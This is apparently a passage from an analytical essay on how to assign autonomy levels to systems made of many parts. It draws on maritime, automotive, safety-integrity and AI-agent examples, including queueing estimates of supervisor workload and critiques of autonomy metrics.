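The rule seems to be informal. None of the standards and scales compared so far contains it, and EASA does the opposite, giving a system that works at several levels the highest of them. Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, treat autonomy as a property of single functions. They call a whole system autonomous if all its functions are and not autonomous if none are, but they think nobody can precisely rank a system that has both kinds. The lowest-level rule agrees with them in the first two cases, but it also ranks every mixed system.

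EASA's rule and the lowest-level rule are both cautious, but EASA's requires a manufacturer to supply evidence for the most independent work the system ever does, while the lowest-level rule requires an owner to plan for the closest human control the system ever needs. If a person steers a boat by joystick but the boat can drop its own anchor when the engine fails, the boat ranks as human-operated under the lowest-level rule. A tester who relied on that label might never test the anchoring.

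### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule runs as follows:

1. The mission needs every component.
2. One component cannot do its part without a certain kind of human input.
3. So the mission needs that kind of human input.

Whether the mission needs every component depends on which components are listed. Kugele and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives itself while its passengers choose the radio station. If the radio counted as a component, the rule would rank the vehicle as human-operated. The list should therefore include only components the mission needs. Even then, the result depends on where the mission begins and ends. Adding a component can lower the minimum level but never raise it, and counting refuelling as part of the mission would put almost every boat at level 0. A buyer and a supplier have to agree on the list before they use the rule.

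The second premise can fail because a component may stop needing human input when engineers connect it to others. On its own, a speed controller needs a person to switch it on and set a speed, which puts it at level 2. If a route planner does both, the controller no longer needs a person. Even very capable software works through simple controllers that wait for commands, so rating each part in isolation would rank nearly every system too low. The rule makes sense only if L(component) is based on the human input the component still needs inside the complete system.

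The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than the rule. It shows that the mission needs the input at some point, not that the machine needs it throughout. The rule also requires a convention that a system's level depends on the closest human control it needs at any time. That convention is sensible for an owner who wants to know whether the joystick can be removed, but less helpful to a manager planning tomorrow's shifts.

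Rating a system by its lowest level also accounts for only one of the people the mission needs. A boat ranked as human-operated because of its launch may need both an operator and a supervisor, which NIST treats as separate roles. A good joystick driver may not know whether a survey plan is sound.

### The survey boat, part by part

Suppose the survey boat has four components and makes a ten-hour voyage.

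| Component | Human input | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery | A person steers by joystick between the slipway and the harbour mouth | 0, human-operated |
| Speed control | Holds a set speed after someone or something switches it on | 2, human-delegated |
| Route planning | Plans and runs the survey under a supervisor's general direction | 3, human-supervised |
| Data logging | Records sonar and position with no help | 5, fully autonomous |

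Under the rule, the whole boat's level is min(0, 2, 3, 5) = 0, or human-operated. This is right in that the boat cannot complete its voyage without a driver. But if launch and recovery take 20 minutes each, the boat needs a driver for 40 of the voyage's 600 minutes, less than 7%, and only a supervisor for the rest.

Averaging the four levels would not solve the problem, because the numbers show only order and the mean, 2.5, is not a level. In its 2005 study, the National Research Council plotted vehicles by the rough percentage of required mission capabilities they handle without direct, real-time human interaction. The survey boat would score about 75% by that measure, since it handles three of the four components itself. That score does not show that the boat depends on a driver to leave the slipway, which the lowest-level rule at least draws attention to.

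### Ranking by mission phase

A simple repair is to apply the rule separately to each phase of the mission:

L(phase) = min L(component needed in that phase)

| Phase | Minutes | Components needed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 | Joystick steering, logging | 0 |
| Transit out | 40 | Route planning, speed control, logging | 3 |
| Survey | 480 | Route planning, speed control, logging | 3 |
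| Transit back | 40 | Route planning, speed control, logging | 3 |
| Recovery | 20 | Joystick steering, logging | 0 |

Speed control does not limit transit to level 2, because this boat's route planner turns it on and sets the speed. Transit would be at level 2 if the operator had to enter a new speed for every leg.

With the second table, the owner can hire a driver for 40 minutes and a supervisor for the other nine hours and 20 minutes. The boat also needs a rule for moving from one phase to the next. If the driver is late when the boat returns to the harbour mouth, it has to wait somewhere safe, and waiting in a tidal channel may require more skill than running survey lines. Phase levels also leave out emergencies. If the owner plans for a person to steer the boat home after a software failure in mid-survey, the owner needs a joystick, a good radio link and a driver on call during a phase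 that the table puts at level 3.

Several published schemes already let the level vary within one voyage. Maritime UK's code of practice gives the example of a vessel at level of control 1 in an area with a vessel traffic service, which monitors and guides shipping, and at level 4 on an open ocean passage. Under the code, two functions can also have different levels at once, as when a vessel navigates at level 4 while deploying a payload at level 2. Under the *International definition of levels of automation in inland navigation* (2022) from the CCNR, the commission that regulates navigation on the Rhine, a barge or other inland craft can also achieve different levels depending on the context.

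The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* applies its provisions to each autonomous or remote function separately, even if people on board handle the others, instead of ranking the whole ship. It defines a voyage phase by a recognisable change in the ship's surroundings or by the start or end of an operation, and a mode of operation by whether functions run autonomously or remotely, with or without people on board. The ship's safety certificate comes with a record that includes a summary of who or what does each task. For the survey boat, such a summary would be more useful than a rating of level 0.

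### SAE's rule for the engaged feature

SAE ties the level to the features engaged at the time. The 2016 edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a feature as a particular capability at a particular level within particular operating conditions, and one vehicle may have several features.

A car might have adaptive cruise control, which is SAE Level 1, and a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. The car is at Level 3 in a jam with the jam system on, at Level 1 on a country road with cruise control on, and at Level 0 when the driver switches both off. The lowest-level rule would rank the car at Level 1 everywhere, even when the jam system is driving and the driver is reading a book.

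Ranking by phase and ranking by engaged feature can give different levels. If the supervisor of the survey boat switches off the route planner in mid-transit and steers by joystick to look at a buoy, the phase table still gives level 3, while an engaged-feature rule gives level 0. The phase table is better for planning a voyage, because nobody knows in advance which features people will turn on or off. An accident investigator needs to know who was steering at the time, so the engaged-feature rule is better for an investigation.

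SAE's levels also contain something close to the lowest-level rule. Levels 3 to 5 require the system to do the whole driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. A car that does everything except watch the road cannot be above Level 2. The rule works here because SAE fixed the list of subtasks in advance and left out choices such as the destination.

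At the bottom of SAE's scale, however, a combination can rank above both of its parts. Cruise control and lane centring are each at Level 1 alone, but a car with both engaged is at Level 2. The lowest-level rule would wrongly put that car at Level 1. On the six-level scale, the two features are human-delegated both separately and together.

SAE defines a type of vehicle that a Level 4 or 5 system drives on every trip. A person may still drive such a vehicle temporarily, on board or remotely, for example in a marshalling yard before dispatch, without changing its type. By the same reasoning, a boat that did everything else by itself would keep its level even if someone steered it off the slipway at launch.

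### Optional and redundant parts

An optional part should not lower the level of the whole system. Suppose the survey boat carries a camera that a biologist ashore can point at passing seabirds. A human operates the camera, but the boat can chart the bay without it, so the camera should lower the boat's level only if the contract includes counting birds.

Redundant parts need a different formula. Suppose the boat can find its position with a satellite receiver, which needs no help, or from bearings to landmarks that a person enters by hand. The mission needs a position, but it does not need both methods. For each function, the best available alternative sets the level, and the function with the lowest result sets the level of the whole:

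L(system) = min over functions of (max over alternatives)

Positioning is then at level 5 rather than level 0. With route planning at level 3, the boat in transit remains at level 3.

This result holds only while the satellite receiver works. If the receiver fails, positioning falls to level 0, and the supervisor suddenly has to enter bearings. The National Research Council notes that a system can survive a failure by switching to a spare, but it is then less reliable and may perform worse. Someone has to decide whether the mission should continue.

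Something also has to choose between the alternatives. If two satellite receivers disagree by 50 metres, the two readings alone don't show which is wrong. If the supervisor has to decide, the choice between receivers becomes a component that needs human input and belongs in the formula. With three receivers, the boat can use the two that agree. The council's 2005 study reports that some uncrewed undersea vehicles used three or four computers in this way to detect and isolate failures.

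### One person's attention

The formulas so far are based on the kind of input each part needs, not the amount, and several small demands can together exceed what one person can handle. Suppose a larger survey vessel has five supervised parts: route planning, sonar, engines, a winch, and a small drone that flies from the deck. Each is at level 3 and needs a quarter of one person's attention. Together they need 125%, so a single supervisor cannot do the job, although the minimum of the five levels is still 3.

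If the owner provides only one supervisor, that person must pause one part, neglect each of them a little, or ignore one completely. In the last two cases, the vessel in practice operates below the level of its lowest part. It no longer meets the level 3 requirement that a person monitor the machine, and it does not reach a higher level because its designers did not build the parts to operate unsupervised.

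Even a total of less than 100% may be too much, because requests for attention do not arrive at convenient times. Let *ρ* be the share of the supervisor's time that the requests take up and *s* the average time needed to deal with one. If requests arrive at random and the time for each varies randomly, a standard model from queueing theory gives an average wait of

*ρs*/(1 − *ρ*)

If each request takes a minute, two of the parts use 50% of the supervisor's time and a request waits one minute on average. With three parts, the average wait is three minutes. With four, the supervisor is busy 100% of the time and the queue keeps growing. An owner who expects trouble to develop within two minutes should stop at two parts per supervisor, and the monitoring research described earlier gives further reasons to leave the supervisor some spare time.

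Kugele and colleagues' definitions make it possible to state the problem exactly. They divide time into steps and record whether the user sends the system any input in each step. A system that needs input at every step is "non-autonomous", and one that keeps needing it from time to time is "intermittent autonomous". They define *α* as the share of steps without input, so a higher *α* means more autonomy.

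Kugele and colleagues apply these definitions to systems with a single function. To extend them to a system of several parts, one can merge the inputs to all the parts into one record. A step is then free of input only if no part needs any, which gives

*α*(system) ≤ min *α*(component)

Suppose one part needs input during odd minutes and another during even minutes. Each has an *α* of 0.5 and is intermittent autonomous. Together they need input every minute, so the whole has an *α* of 0 and is non-autonomous. If both needed input in the same minutes, *α* would stay at 0.5. The lowest component's level is therefore an upper limit on the level of the whole, at least when the mission needs all the parts all the time.

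People could disagree about whether the six-level scale would put such a system below level 3. The supervisor still gives general direction, but does so continuously. Someone who thinks levels measure the kind of input will leave the vessel at level 3 and record that it needs two supervisors. A specification can avoid the dispute by stating both the level and the number of people on duty.

### Reliability and safety integrity

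The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link makes it tempting to treat reliability in the same way. But if the voyage needs every part, and the parts fail independently, the reliability of the whole is the product of their reliabilities. Five necessary parts that each have a 99% chance of lasting the voyage give

0.99⁵ = 0.951

About one voyage in 20 would fail, not one in 100. With 20 such parts, the chance of success falls to 82%.

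Joint reliability can be at most that of the least reliable part. The five parts would have a joint reliability of 0.99 only if they always failed together, for example because a shared power supply was the only thing that ever stopped them. In the worst case, where no two ever failed on the same voyage, it would be 0.95. Independent failures give a joint reliability close to 0.95.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two independent radios is enough and each has a 90% chance of lasting the voyage, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. Adding spare level 2 autopilots, however, does not raise the autopilot system above level 2.

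IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, contains a real lowest-level rule, but for something other than autonomy. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, to a safety function such as stopping the boat before it hits something. A higher SIL requires a lower chance of dangerous failure and a stricter development process. The 2010 edition has this to offer on combining parts:

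| Arrangement | Highest SIL that the hardware design allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In series: the function needs every element | The lowest SIL among the elements | Sensor at SIL 3, computer at SIL 2 and brake at SIL 3 give SIL 2 |
| In parallel: the function survives *N* faults | The highest SIL among the channels, plus *N* | Two channels at SIL 2, either of which is enough, give SIL 3 |

These are upper limits, so here too a system can rate lower than its lowest component. Engineers must also show that the failure rate of the complete function is low enough, and the failure rates of elements in series add up. For a function in continuous or frequent use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Three elements in series with 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours each would all meet that requirement, but together they have 1.5, which meets only SIL 1.

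The extra level for parallel channels is also conditional. Two identical computers with the same software mistake will fail at the same moment, so the standard covers design faults separately. A combination counts as one level better against such faults only if its elements are sufficiently independent.

The comparison somewhat supports the lowest-level rule for autonomy, since experienced safety engineers use a minimum for parts in series. But a SIL applies to one safety function, not to a whole machine. A boat can have an emergency stop at SIL 2 and a fire alarm at SIL 1, and the standard does not combine them into a SIL for the boat.

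### When a part fails in service

A vessel's level can fall during a voyage. In *Environment, Autonomy and Supervision*, a paper in ACT's workshop report, Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire describes a vessel whose obstacle avoidance breaks down. The mission may still be possible, but the vessel may drop to a lower level of autonomy and need closer supervision to keep the risk the same.

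The boat may need much more supervision. Suppose a fishing vessel and the survey boat are closing at 6 metres per second, and the supervisor's camera first shows the vessel at 900 metres. They will meet in 150 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to respond must look at the screen at least every 110 seconds. When the boat avoided traffic by itself, one look every ten minutes may have been enough to follow the survey. If each look takes 15 seconds, the boat's share of the supervisor's attention rises from 2.5% to almost 14%.

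The boat falls from level 3 to level 2 on the six-level scale if all it can now do safely is follow its planned lines while a person watches for traffic. Applied strictly, the lowest-level rule could put it at level 0, because a person now does all the obstacle avoidance. Level 0 exaggerates the loss, since the autopilot still steers and the person has to act only when something is in the way.

ACT describes three levels of supervision, called attended, monitored and independent. In attended operation, alert watchkeepers supervise the vessel continuously and are ready to act. A boat in a busy channel with no working obstacle avoidance would need this level. In one of the report's scenarios, an organisation would probably choose attended operation for a vessel without warning systems, because someone has to watch the video, radar and ship-identification signals constantly and also check the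 sonar data.

Besides more supervision, ACT suggests compensating with other systems to keep the same level of autonomy. A boat that has lost its radar might detect ships with a camera, though perhaps not in fog. Schmidt bases the risk on the surroundings as well as on autonomy and supervision, so the owner could also reduce it by sending the boat to emptier water.

The International Maritime Organization names three states that may follow. In a "degraded state", the ship has departed from normal operation in a way that could lead to a fallback. A "fallback state" is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its stated capabilities and limits. In an "unsafe state", the ship has gone outside those limits without entering a fallback state. If a supervisor starts watching the boat closely, and its approved limits allow that arrangement, losing obstacle avoidance leads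 only to a degraded state. If everyone ashore is busy, the boat should enter its fallback state, perhaps by anchoring. If it carries on instead, it is in an unsafe state.

An owner can prepare for this before the voyage by recalculating the level with each component missing, then listing each fault with the new level, the person who has to respond, and the time available. The list helps only with faults that the boat detects. If the radar keeps running but misses small vessels, the level falls without anyone knowing, and the supervisor continues to look every ten minutes.

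On SAE's scale, a failure does not lower the level in this way, because the level already specifies who deals with failures. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the example of a Level 4 vehicle that has a serious failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and calls for help. It may also continue at reduced speed, still at Level 4. Schmidt's levels describe what a vessel can do now, whereas SAE's describe the role that designers gave a vehicle. A supervisor needs the current level, so a display that showed only the design level would be misleading after a fault.

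### Teams of vehicles and agents

Whether the lowest-level rule applies to a team of boats depends on whether the mission needs each particular boat. Suppose five boats chart a bay, four of them at level 3 and one that a person must steer. If the steered boat carries the only sonar that reaches the bottom of the deep channel, the mission needs someone to steer it. If all five carry the same sonar, the other four can take over its survey lines, and the team needs only supervision, though it will finish later. The National Research Council expected that spreading autonomy among collaborating vehicles would add redundancy, because the team could redistribute roles after a failure.

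Messina and Albus describe autonomy levels in three tiers: subsystems, systems, and systems of systems, such as a team of vehicles. Within each tier they consider the difficulty of the task and the surroundings, human involvement, and several measures of quality. A team's level can then be based on its own work, which is safer than calculating it from its members' levels.

A vehicle's need for human input can also depend on its team. The workshop report by ACT describes an arrangement in which a crewed ship handles collision avoidance for itself and for the autonomous vessels around it. The vessels keep their places by receiving the ship's position by radio or by detecting the ship with radar or a laser scanner. The lowest-level rule would rank the group as human-operated because people steer the ship, even though one crew is doing the work of several. If the ship turns back, all the autonomous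 vessels lose their collision avoidance at once.

A supervisor's attention limits the size of a team more than the level does. The Royal Navy's proposed levels, which Maritime UK reprints, describe a system's automation and its human oversight separately. Under "close control", an operator supervises continuously. Under "loose control", supervision may be intermittent, and one operator may supervise several systems. At the earlier figure of 2.5% per boat, 20 boats would take up half of a supervisor's time. If one boat lost its obstacle avoidance, the total would rise to about 61%. If a faulty software update disabled obstacle avoidance on all 20, the total would be 273%, or almost three people's time. The owner has to plan for shared faults like this, which can't be predicted from the level of each boat or the minimum for the fleet.

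Software agents in a chain raise the same questions. Suppose an online shop uses three agents to handle refunds. One reads the customer's request, another checks it against the shop's policy, and a third makes the payment. If the third agent needs an employee's approval for every refund over £500, the whole chain does too, so the lowest-level rule is correct.

The shop could then let the checking agent give that approval. The paying agent would get its input from software, as the speed controller does from the route planner. A rule that took the minimum of the agents' certified levels would still rank the chain as needing human approval, although no person sees the refunds. The shop should therefore trace every approval back to a named employee before relying on the rule.

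Replacing the employee with another agent may also remove more protection than the shop expects. If each agent misses 10% of bad refunds and their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad refunds get past both. But if both agents run on the same language model, a forged receipt that fools one may also fool the other, and the share that gets past both could be close to 10%.

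## Whether one level can describe a whole system

The lowest-level rule gives a system a single rank by ignoring what most of its parts can do. The National Research Council argued in 2005 that no single number could describe a system much better, because a mission consists of many activities and designers can automate each one to a different extent. It proposed describing a machine by two quantities. NIST's model uses three, and a panel of Pentagon advisers later recommended giving up levels.

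### Mission complexity and degree of autonomy

In the National Research Council's model, mission complexity is the number of different things a machine and its operators can do between them, such as launching, searching for targets, avoiding bad weather and flying in formation. Degree of autonomy is how much of this the machine does without people, from 0 to 100%.

The council's two extreme examples were a thermostat, which is 100% autonomous but does only one simple thing, and a crewed fighter aircraft, which carries out a complex mission with little automation beyond functions such as the autopilot. A scale that runs only from manual to autonomous puts the thermostat far above the fighter.

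The council plotted rough estimates of autonomy and task complexity for several real uncrewed vehicles, including the Predator and Global Hawk aircraft. The vehicles lay close to a diagonal line, with the more autonomous ones doing more complex work. The council concluded that the usual scales rank machines by a combination of autonomy and task complexity. On the Army's ten-level scale, for example, levels 6 and 7 both allow "some operator help", and the main difference is that a level 7 vehicle can cross more complex terrain.

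Designers who follow such a scale may overlook machines that lie off the diagonal, such as a cheap boat that does one simple job with no help. The council wanted designers to treat autonomy as one feature to trade against others. For example, a vehicle with low endurance that replans quickly can achieve as much as one with high endurance that replans slowly. A survey boat that can stay out for ten hours but spends four of them waiting for new instructions does no more surveying than one that can stay out for only six hours but replans at once.

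The council also multiplied the two quantities to get a single figure for "mission autonomy", on a scale from 1 to 10. This brings back the original problem. Suppose the fighter scores 10 for complexity and is 10% autonomous, while the thermostat scores 1 and is 100% autonomous. Both then score 1 for mission autonomy, although the council chose these machines because they are so different. A buyer learns more from the two separate figures.

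### NIST's three axes

NIST's model has separate axes for mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. Huang and Messina (2007) describe a set of metrics for each axis in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*. According to *Autonomy levels*, a RoboticLab guide, the model shows how evaluators could combine the results of several tests into a level.

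Two hypothetical boats each need a person's help for six minutes in a ten-hour day. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Lake boat | Harbour boat |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Takes water samples at four fixed points | Charts the seabed and replans its lines around ships |
| Surroundings | Calm water, no traffic | Tides, ferries and fog |
| Mission complexity | 2 | 7 |
| Environmental complexity | 1 | 8 |
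| Independence from people | 9 | 9 |

A scale based only on independence would give the boats the same rank. NIST's model also rates them equally on independence, but places them far apart on its other two axes.

The independence score is valid only for the job and surroundings in which it was measured. If the lake boat were moved to the harbour, an operator would have to steer it round every ferry, and its score might fall from 9 to 2 even though the boat itself had not changed.

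Combining the axes causes the same problem as multiplying the council's two quantities. The lake boat's average score is 4 and the harbour boat's is 8. A third boat, which a person steers by joystick through a fairly difficult survey in fairly busy water, might score 5, 5 and 2. Its average would equal the lake boat's, although it needs an operator nearly all day.

Three separate scores avoid this, but they take more work and leave more room for dispute, because evaluators have to choose and weight the metrics. Difficulty also depends partly on the machine, since fog is a serious obstacle for a boat that relies on cameras but a minor one for a boat with radar. *Autonomy levels* also covers a later measure, NCAP, which leaves out the context and is meant to predict a machine's potential. That would be convenient for a buyer who has not yet chosen a mission, but without context it cannot show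 how the lake boat would cope in the harbour.

### The case for abandoning levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further than either model by recommending that the department stop using levels. The board advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counter-productive.

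One reason was that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how well it and its operators work together. Another was that a vehicle can be at several levels at once, because people may control some of its functions and delegate others.

The task force objected most strongly to using levels as a development plan. It traced this practice to a misreading of Thomas Sheridan, whose levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time in a mission. Military planners had turned them into a series of goals for engineers. A team that has to reach the next level adds whatever functions that level requires, whether or not they help with the mission. The task force thought this produced brittle machines, which work well in expected conditions but need extra staff in unexpected ones.

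It also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. In its view, there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

As a replacement, the task force proposed that designers examine every system from three points of view. One is the chain of command, from the vehicle's operator through the team leader to the mission commander. Each makes different decisions, and software could help with any of them. In the survey boat example, software that assigns ten boats to ten bays may save more work than software that improves one boat's steering. Another is the mission's timeline, because the best division of work may differ between launch, survey and recovery.

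The remaining point of view is a list of five trade-offs. The second column gives invented examples of problems that can arise when designers add autonomy without considering each trade-off.

| Trade-off | Possible problem with survey boats |
|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions, or resilience to surprises | The software finds the shortest route in calm water but cannot cope with a strong current |
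| Efficiency in following a plan, or thoroughness in checking it | The boat keeps running its lines after weed has covered the sonar |
| Central or distributed decisions | Five boats each plan well, but someone has to spend all day keeping them apart |
| Local or global view | The supervisor has five detailed camera pictures and misses the storm approaching the bay |
| Short-term or long-term goals | The boat finishes today's lines but drains the battery it needs for tomorrow's |

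The Defense Science Board reported, for example, that the growing amount of data collected by Predator aircraft led to a 30% increase in analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. A planner could not foresee this from the autonomy level assigned to the aircraft.

These examples show that automating one part of a system can create work elsewhere. The task force did not compare projects that used levels with projects that did not, so the examples cannot establish that levels caused the problem. The task force also offered its own framework only as a candidate for others to refine.

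The claim that no system is fully autonomous depends on what counts as supervision. People set every machine's goals and limits, but an owner still needs to know whether someone has to monitor it day and night. A contract can specify this by citing the definition of level 5, but the task force's framework provides no equally short wording.

### A level describes a machine in use

Newman (2020) raises a different objection in *Coming to Terms*, an article for the aviation magazine *Vertiflite*. The article argues that autonomy does not belong to the machine, because developers create automation and users grant autonomy. On this view, a machine is either supervised or autonomous for each task, with no levels in between. It is supervised if a person watches and is able and willing to step in, and autonomous if the person could step in but does not watch. Newman would reserve the term "levels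 of automation" for what a machine can do.

By this definition, the survey boat becomes autonomous whenever its supervisor leaves the desk. The definition would be useful to an accident investigator, because it describes who was in control, but it is less useful to a designer, who cannot know when the supervisor will leave. Two categories are also too few for some purposes, since they would group an autopilot with a boat that plans its own survey whenever someone is watching both.

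Newman's main point also applies to scales with more than two categories. An X-45 could move up a level on its own scale if commanders removed the operator's override, and software agents change level even more easily. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents that uses the five levels based on the user's role, found that one product could be at level 1 in ordinary chat and at levels 3 to 5 during longer research.

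Users also change how they supervise the same product. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Anthropic concluded that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and depends on the model, the user and the product's design.

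Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer actions in advance than less experienced users, which suggests a higher level of autonomy, but they corrected the agent more often while it worked. It is therefore hard to say which group gave the agent more autonomy, and assigning Claude Code a single level would hide both differences.

### The case for keeping a rank

People who defend levels can accept much of this. Buyers, builders and regulators rarely have time to study a full description of every machine, and a level gives them a quick starting point. A harbour master who hears that a boat is human-supervised knows to ask for the supervisor's phone number. *Autonomy levels* adds that levels are useful because different regulations may apply at different levels and because planners sometimes have to forecast how a system will perform.

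Defenders of these scales can also rank each function instead of the whole machine. This answers the objection that a vehicle may be at several levels at once, and it keeps the short level names, but it makes the description longer. A boat with eight functions and five mission phases could need 40 ranks, and a supervisor may then prefer a sentence about who does what.

van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, tried to combine the two approaches. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence supported the study. They wanted a shared language for designers, engineers, commanders and policy-makers, so they started from an eight-level NASA scale and gave each level a name. The scale divides a decision into four steps: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting.

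### A naval comparison of uniform and mixed levels

The TNO team designed screens for people who supervise a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. One design used level 4 of the NASA scale throughout. At this level, the software proposes and ranks tasks, and the person chooses one. The other design used level 6. At that level, the person sets goals, and the software chooses tasks, starts them and reports what it is doing. The person can intervene only after a task has begun.

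Two experts in naval operations tried both designs in a three-step scenario that escalated from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear preference. Each level had strengths in different situations.

van Tuijn and colleagues then designed a mixed version:

| Step | Level | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6 | The software gathers and filters information; the person can look at the details |
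| Orient | 6, with some of level 4's openness | The software interprets the situation and gives its reasons; the person can check the unfiltered picture |
| Decide | 4, with level 6 explanations | The software ranks possible actions; the person can overrule the ranking or create other actions |
| Act | 4 or 6 | The person approves actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict; the software carries out routine manoeuvres by itself |

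Two more experts assessed this version using a similar method. The team concluded that the preferred level varied with the situation and between the steps of a decision, which supports the argument against assigning one level to the whole system.

The evidence is thin because only four experts took part, and the second pair assessed a new design that already drew on the first pair's comments. The results are opinions, with no figures for errors, missed threats or response times. van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated their claims for the mixed version. They also list its likely drawbacks: operators may lose track of which mode is on or rely too much on the software's early interpretation, and the system may cost more to develop. A stronger test would have many crews use all three versions in varied order and would include some software failures.

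The study describes its level 4 as keeping the person "in the loop", but if the person does not choose a task within a set time, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. A more detailed design applies the same rule to "human-approved" actions, which can begin either after approval or when the time for a veto runs out. An officer who heard only the label might assume that the software will not act without a reply. For an action that could escalate a conflict, the time limit matters more than whether the level is 4 or 6.

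### Measuring a level from behaviour

If a machine's level depends on how people use it, watching it at work is the obvious way to find the level. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) proposed a method for observers who have no access to a machine's design or goals, such as soldiers who meet an unknown vehicle. Earlier measures needed that information.

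The method compares the machine's actions with a recorded list of what a person would do. It treats each as a string of symbols and calculates the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to make one string match the other. If a person would turn left, go straight and turn right, and the boat does the same after one extra left turn, the distance is 1. A larger distance means a higher level, and any distance below 2 gives level 1. Pittman treats the result as a minimum, because an observer cannot know what else the machine could do.

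Pittman did not test the idea on any machine, and it depends on the doubtful assumption that autonomous machines behave less like people. A boat that had learned to steer exactly like a skilled helmsman would score 0. A remote operator with an unsteady hand could produce a high score, so the score would not even be a reliable minimum.

Another approach measures the difficulty of the tasks a machine can do alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines a software agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate passes a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of tasks of complexity 1, 96% at complexity 2, 91% at complexity 3 and 70% at complexity 4. Its level is 3 with a threshold of 90%, but 2 with a threshold of 95%. The threshold helps people decide which jobs to hand over, but the resulting level measures ability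 rather than how much control people have given up. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes most agent evaluations and recommends measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. But a faster model would finish the same work sooner and appear less autonomous. A company that aimed for long turns could also get them by training the agent to ask fewer questions, even when it should ask. Gyagenda and Roth object to some earlier autonomy metrics on these grounds, citing Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

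In a separate analysis, the company had its model Claude score the autonomy of almost a million individual actions from 1 to 10. It presents the scores as comparisons, not precise measurements. Staff checked by hand Claude's judgments about whether a person was involved. Claude was nearly always right when it found no involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The check supports this part of the classification but does not validate the ten-point scale.

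Inspecting the software avoids some of these problems. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three people rate the code of ten agent applications for features such as what actions they could take and when they consulted a user. The raters' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.30 for the actions an application could take. Raters also cannot tell from code how an agent responds to a real user, and they can agree with one another and still be wrong.

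To validate a behavioural measure, researchers would need a set of machines whose division of work they already knew. Observers without that knowledge would apply the measure, and the researchers would check whether it gave the right levels, including on unfamiliar jobs. No behavioural measure appears to have passed such a test. The categories have had little testing either. Walsh, Trumbach and Payne (2025), in *Autonomy in AI Systems*, noted that a taxonomy from 2021 had been little tested, and set out to test its usefulness by reviewing and text-mining the literature. This method can show whether the categories match how people write about machines, but not whether they match how machines behave.

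For now, measurements are more useful for supplementing a level than for assigning one. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents for chemistry, suggests reporting the number of required human approvals divided by the number of important decisions. If two agents at the same level each make 40 important decisions, and one needs two approvals while the other needs ten, their rates are 5% and 25%. A laboratory that also knows how long each approval takes can use these figures to plan its staffing.

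### Which uses of a single rank survive

A single level works well for one function in one mode under stated conditions. For example, "human-delegated steering in open water" names the activity, as the National Research Council would want, and describes an arrangement at a particular time, as Sheridan intended levels to do. If the operator changes the mode, the level changes too.

A rank for a whole machine can also help a regulator decide which questions to ask, but it cannot replace the answers. A wrong rank then leads to some unnecessary paperwork or an extra inspection, as long as the regulator reads the answers and the rules specify how to rank a machine whose functions are at different levels.

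Products can be safely compared by autonomy level only if they do the same job in the same surroundings. A buyer who chose between the lake boat and the harbour boat by level alone could end up with one that has never operated around ferries. The level also can't determine how many staff a system needs, because Claude Code's users supervised the same product in different ways and the Predator's analysts worked far from the aircraft.

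The objections are strongest when a rank is used as a development goal or a mark of quality. A company that promises a level 4 boat by a certain date may spend its money on making the boat steer itself, when its customers would gain more from a boat that detects weed on its sonar.
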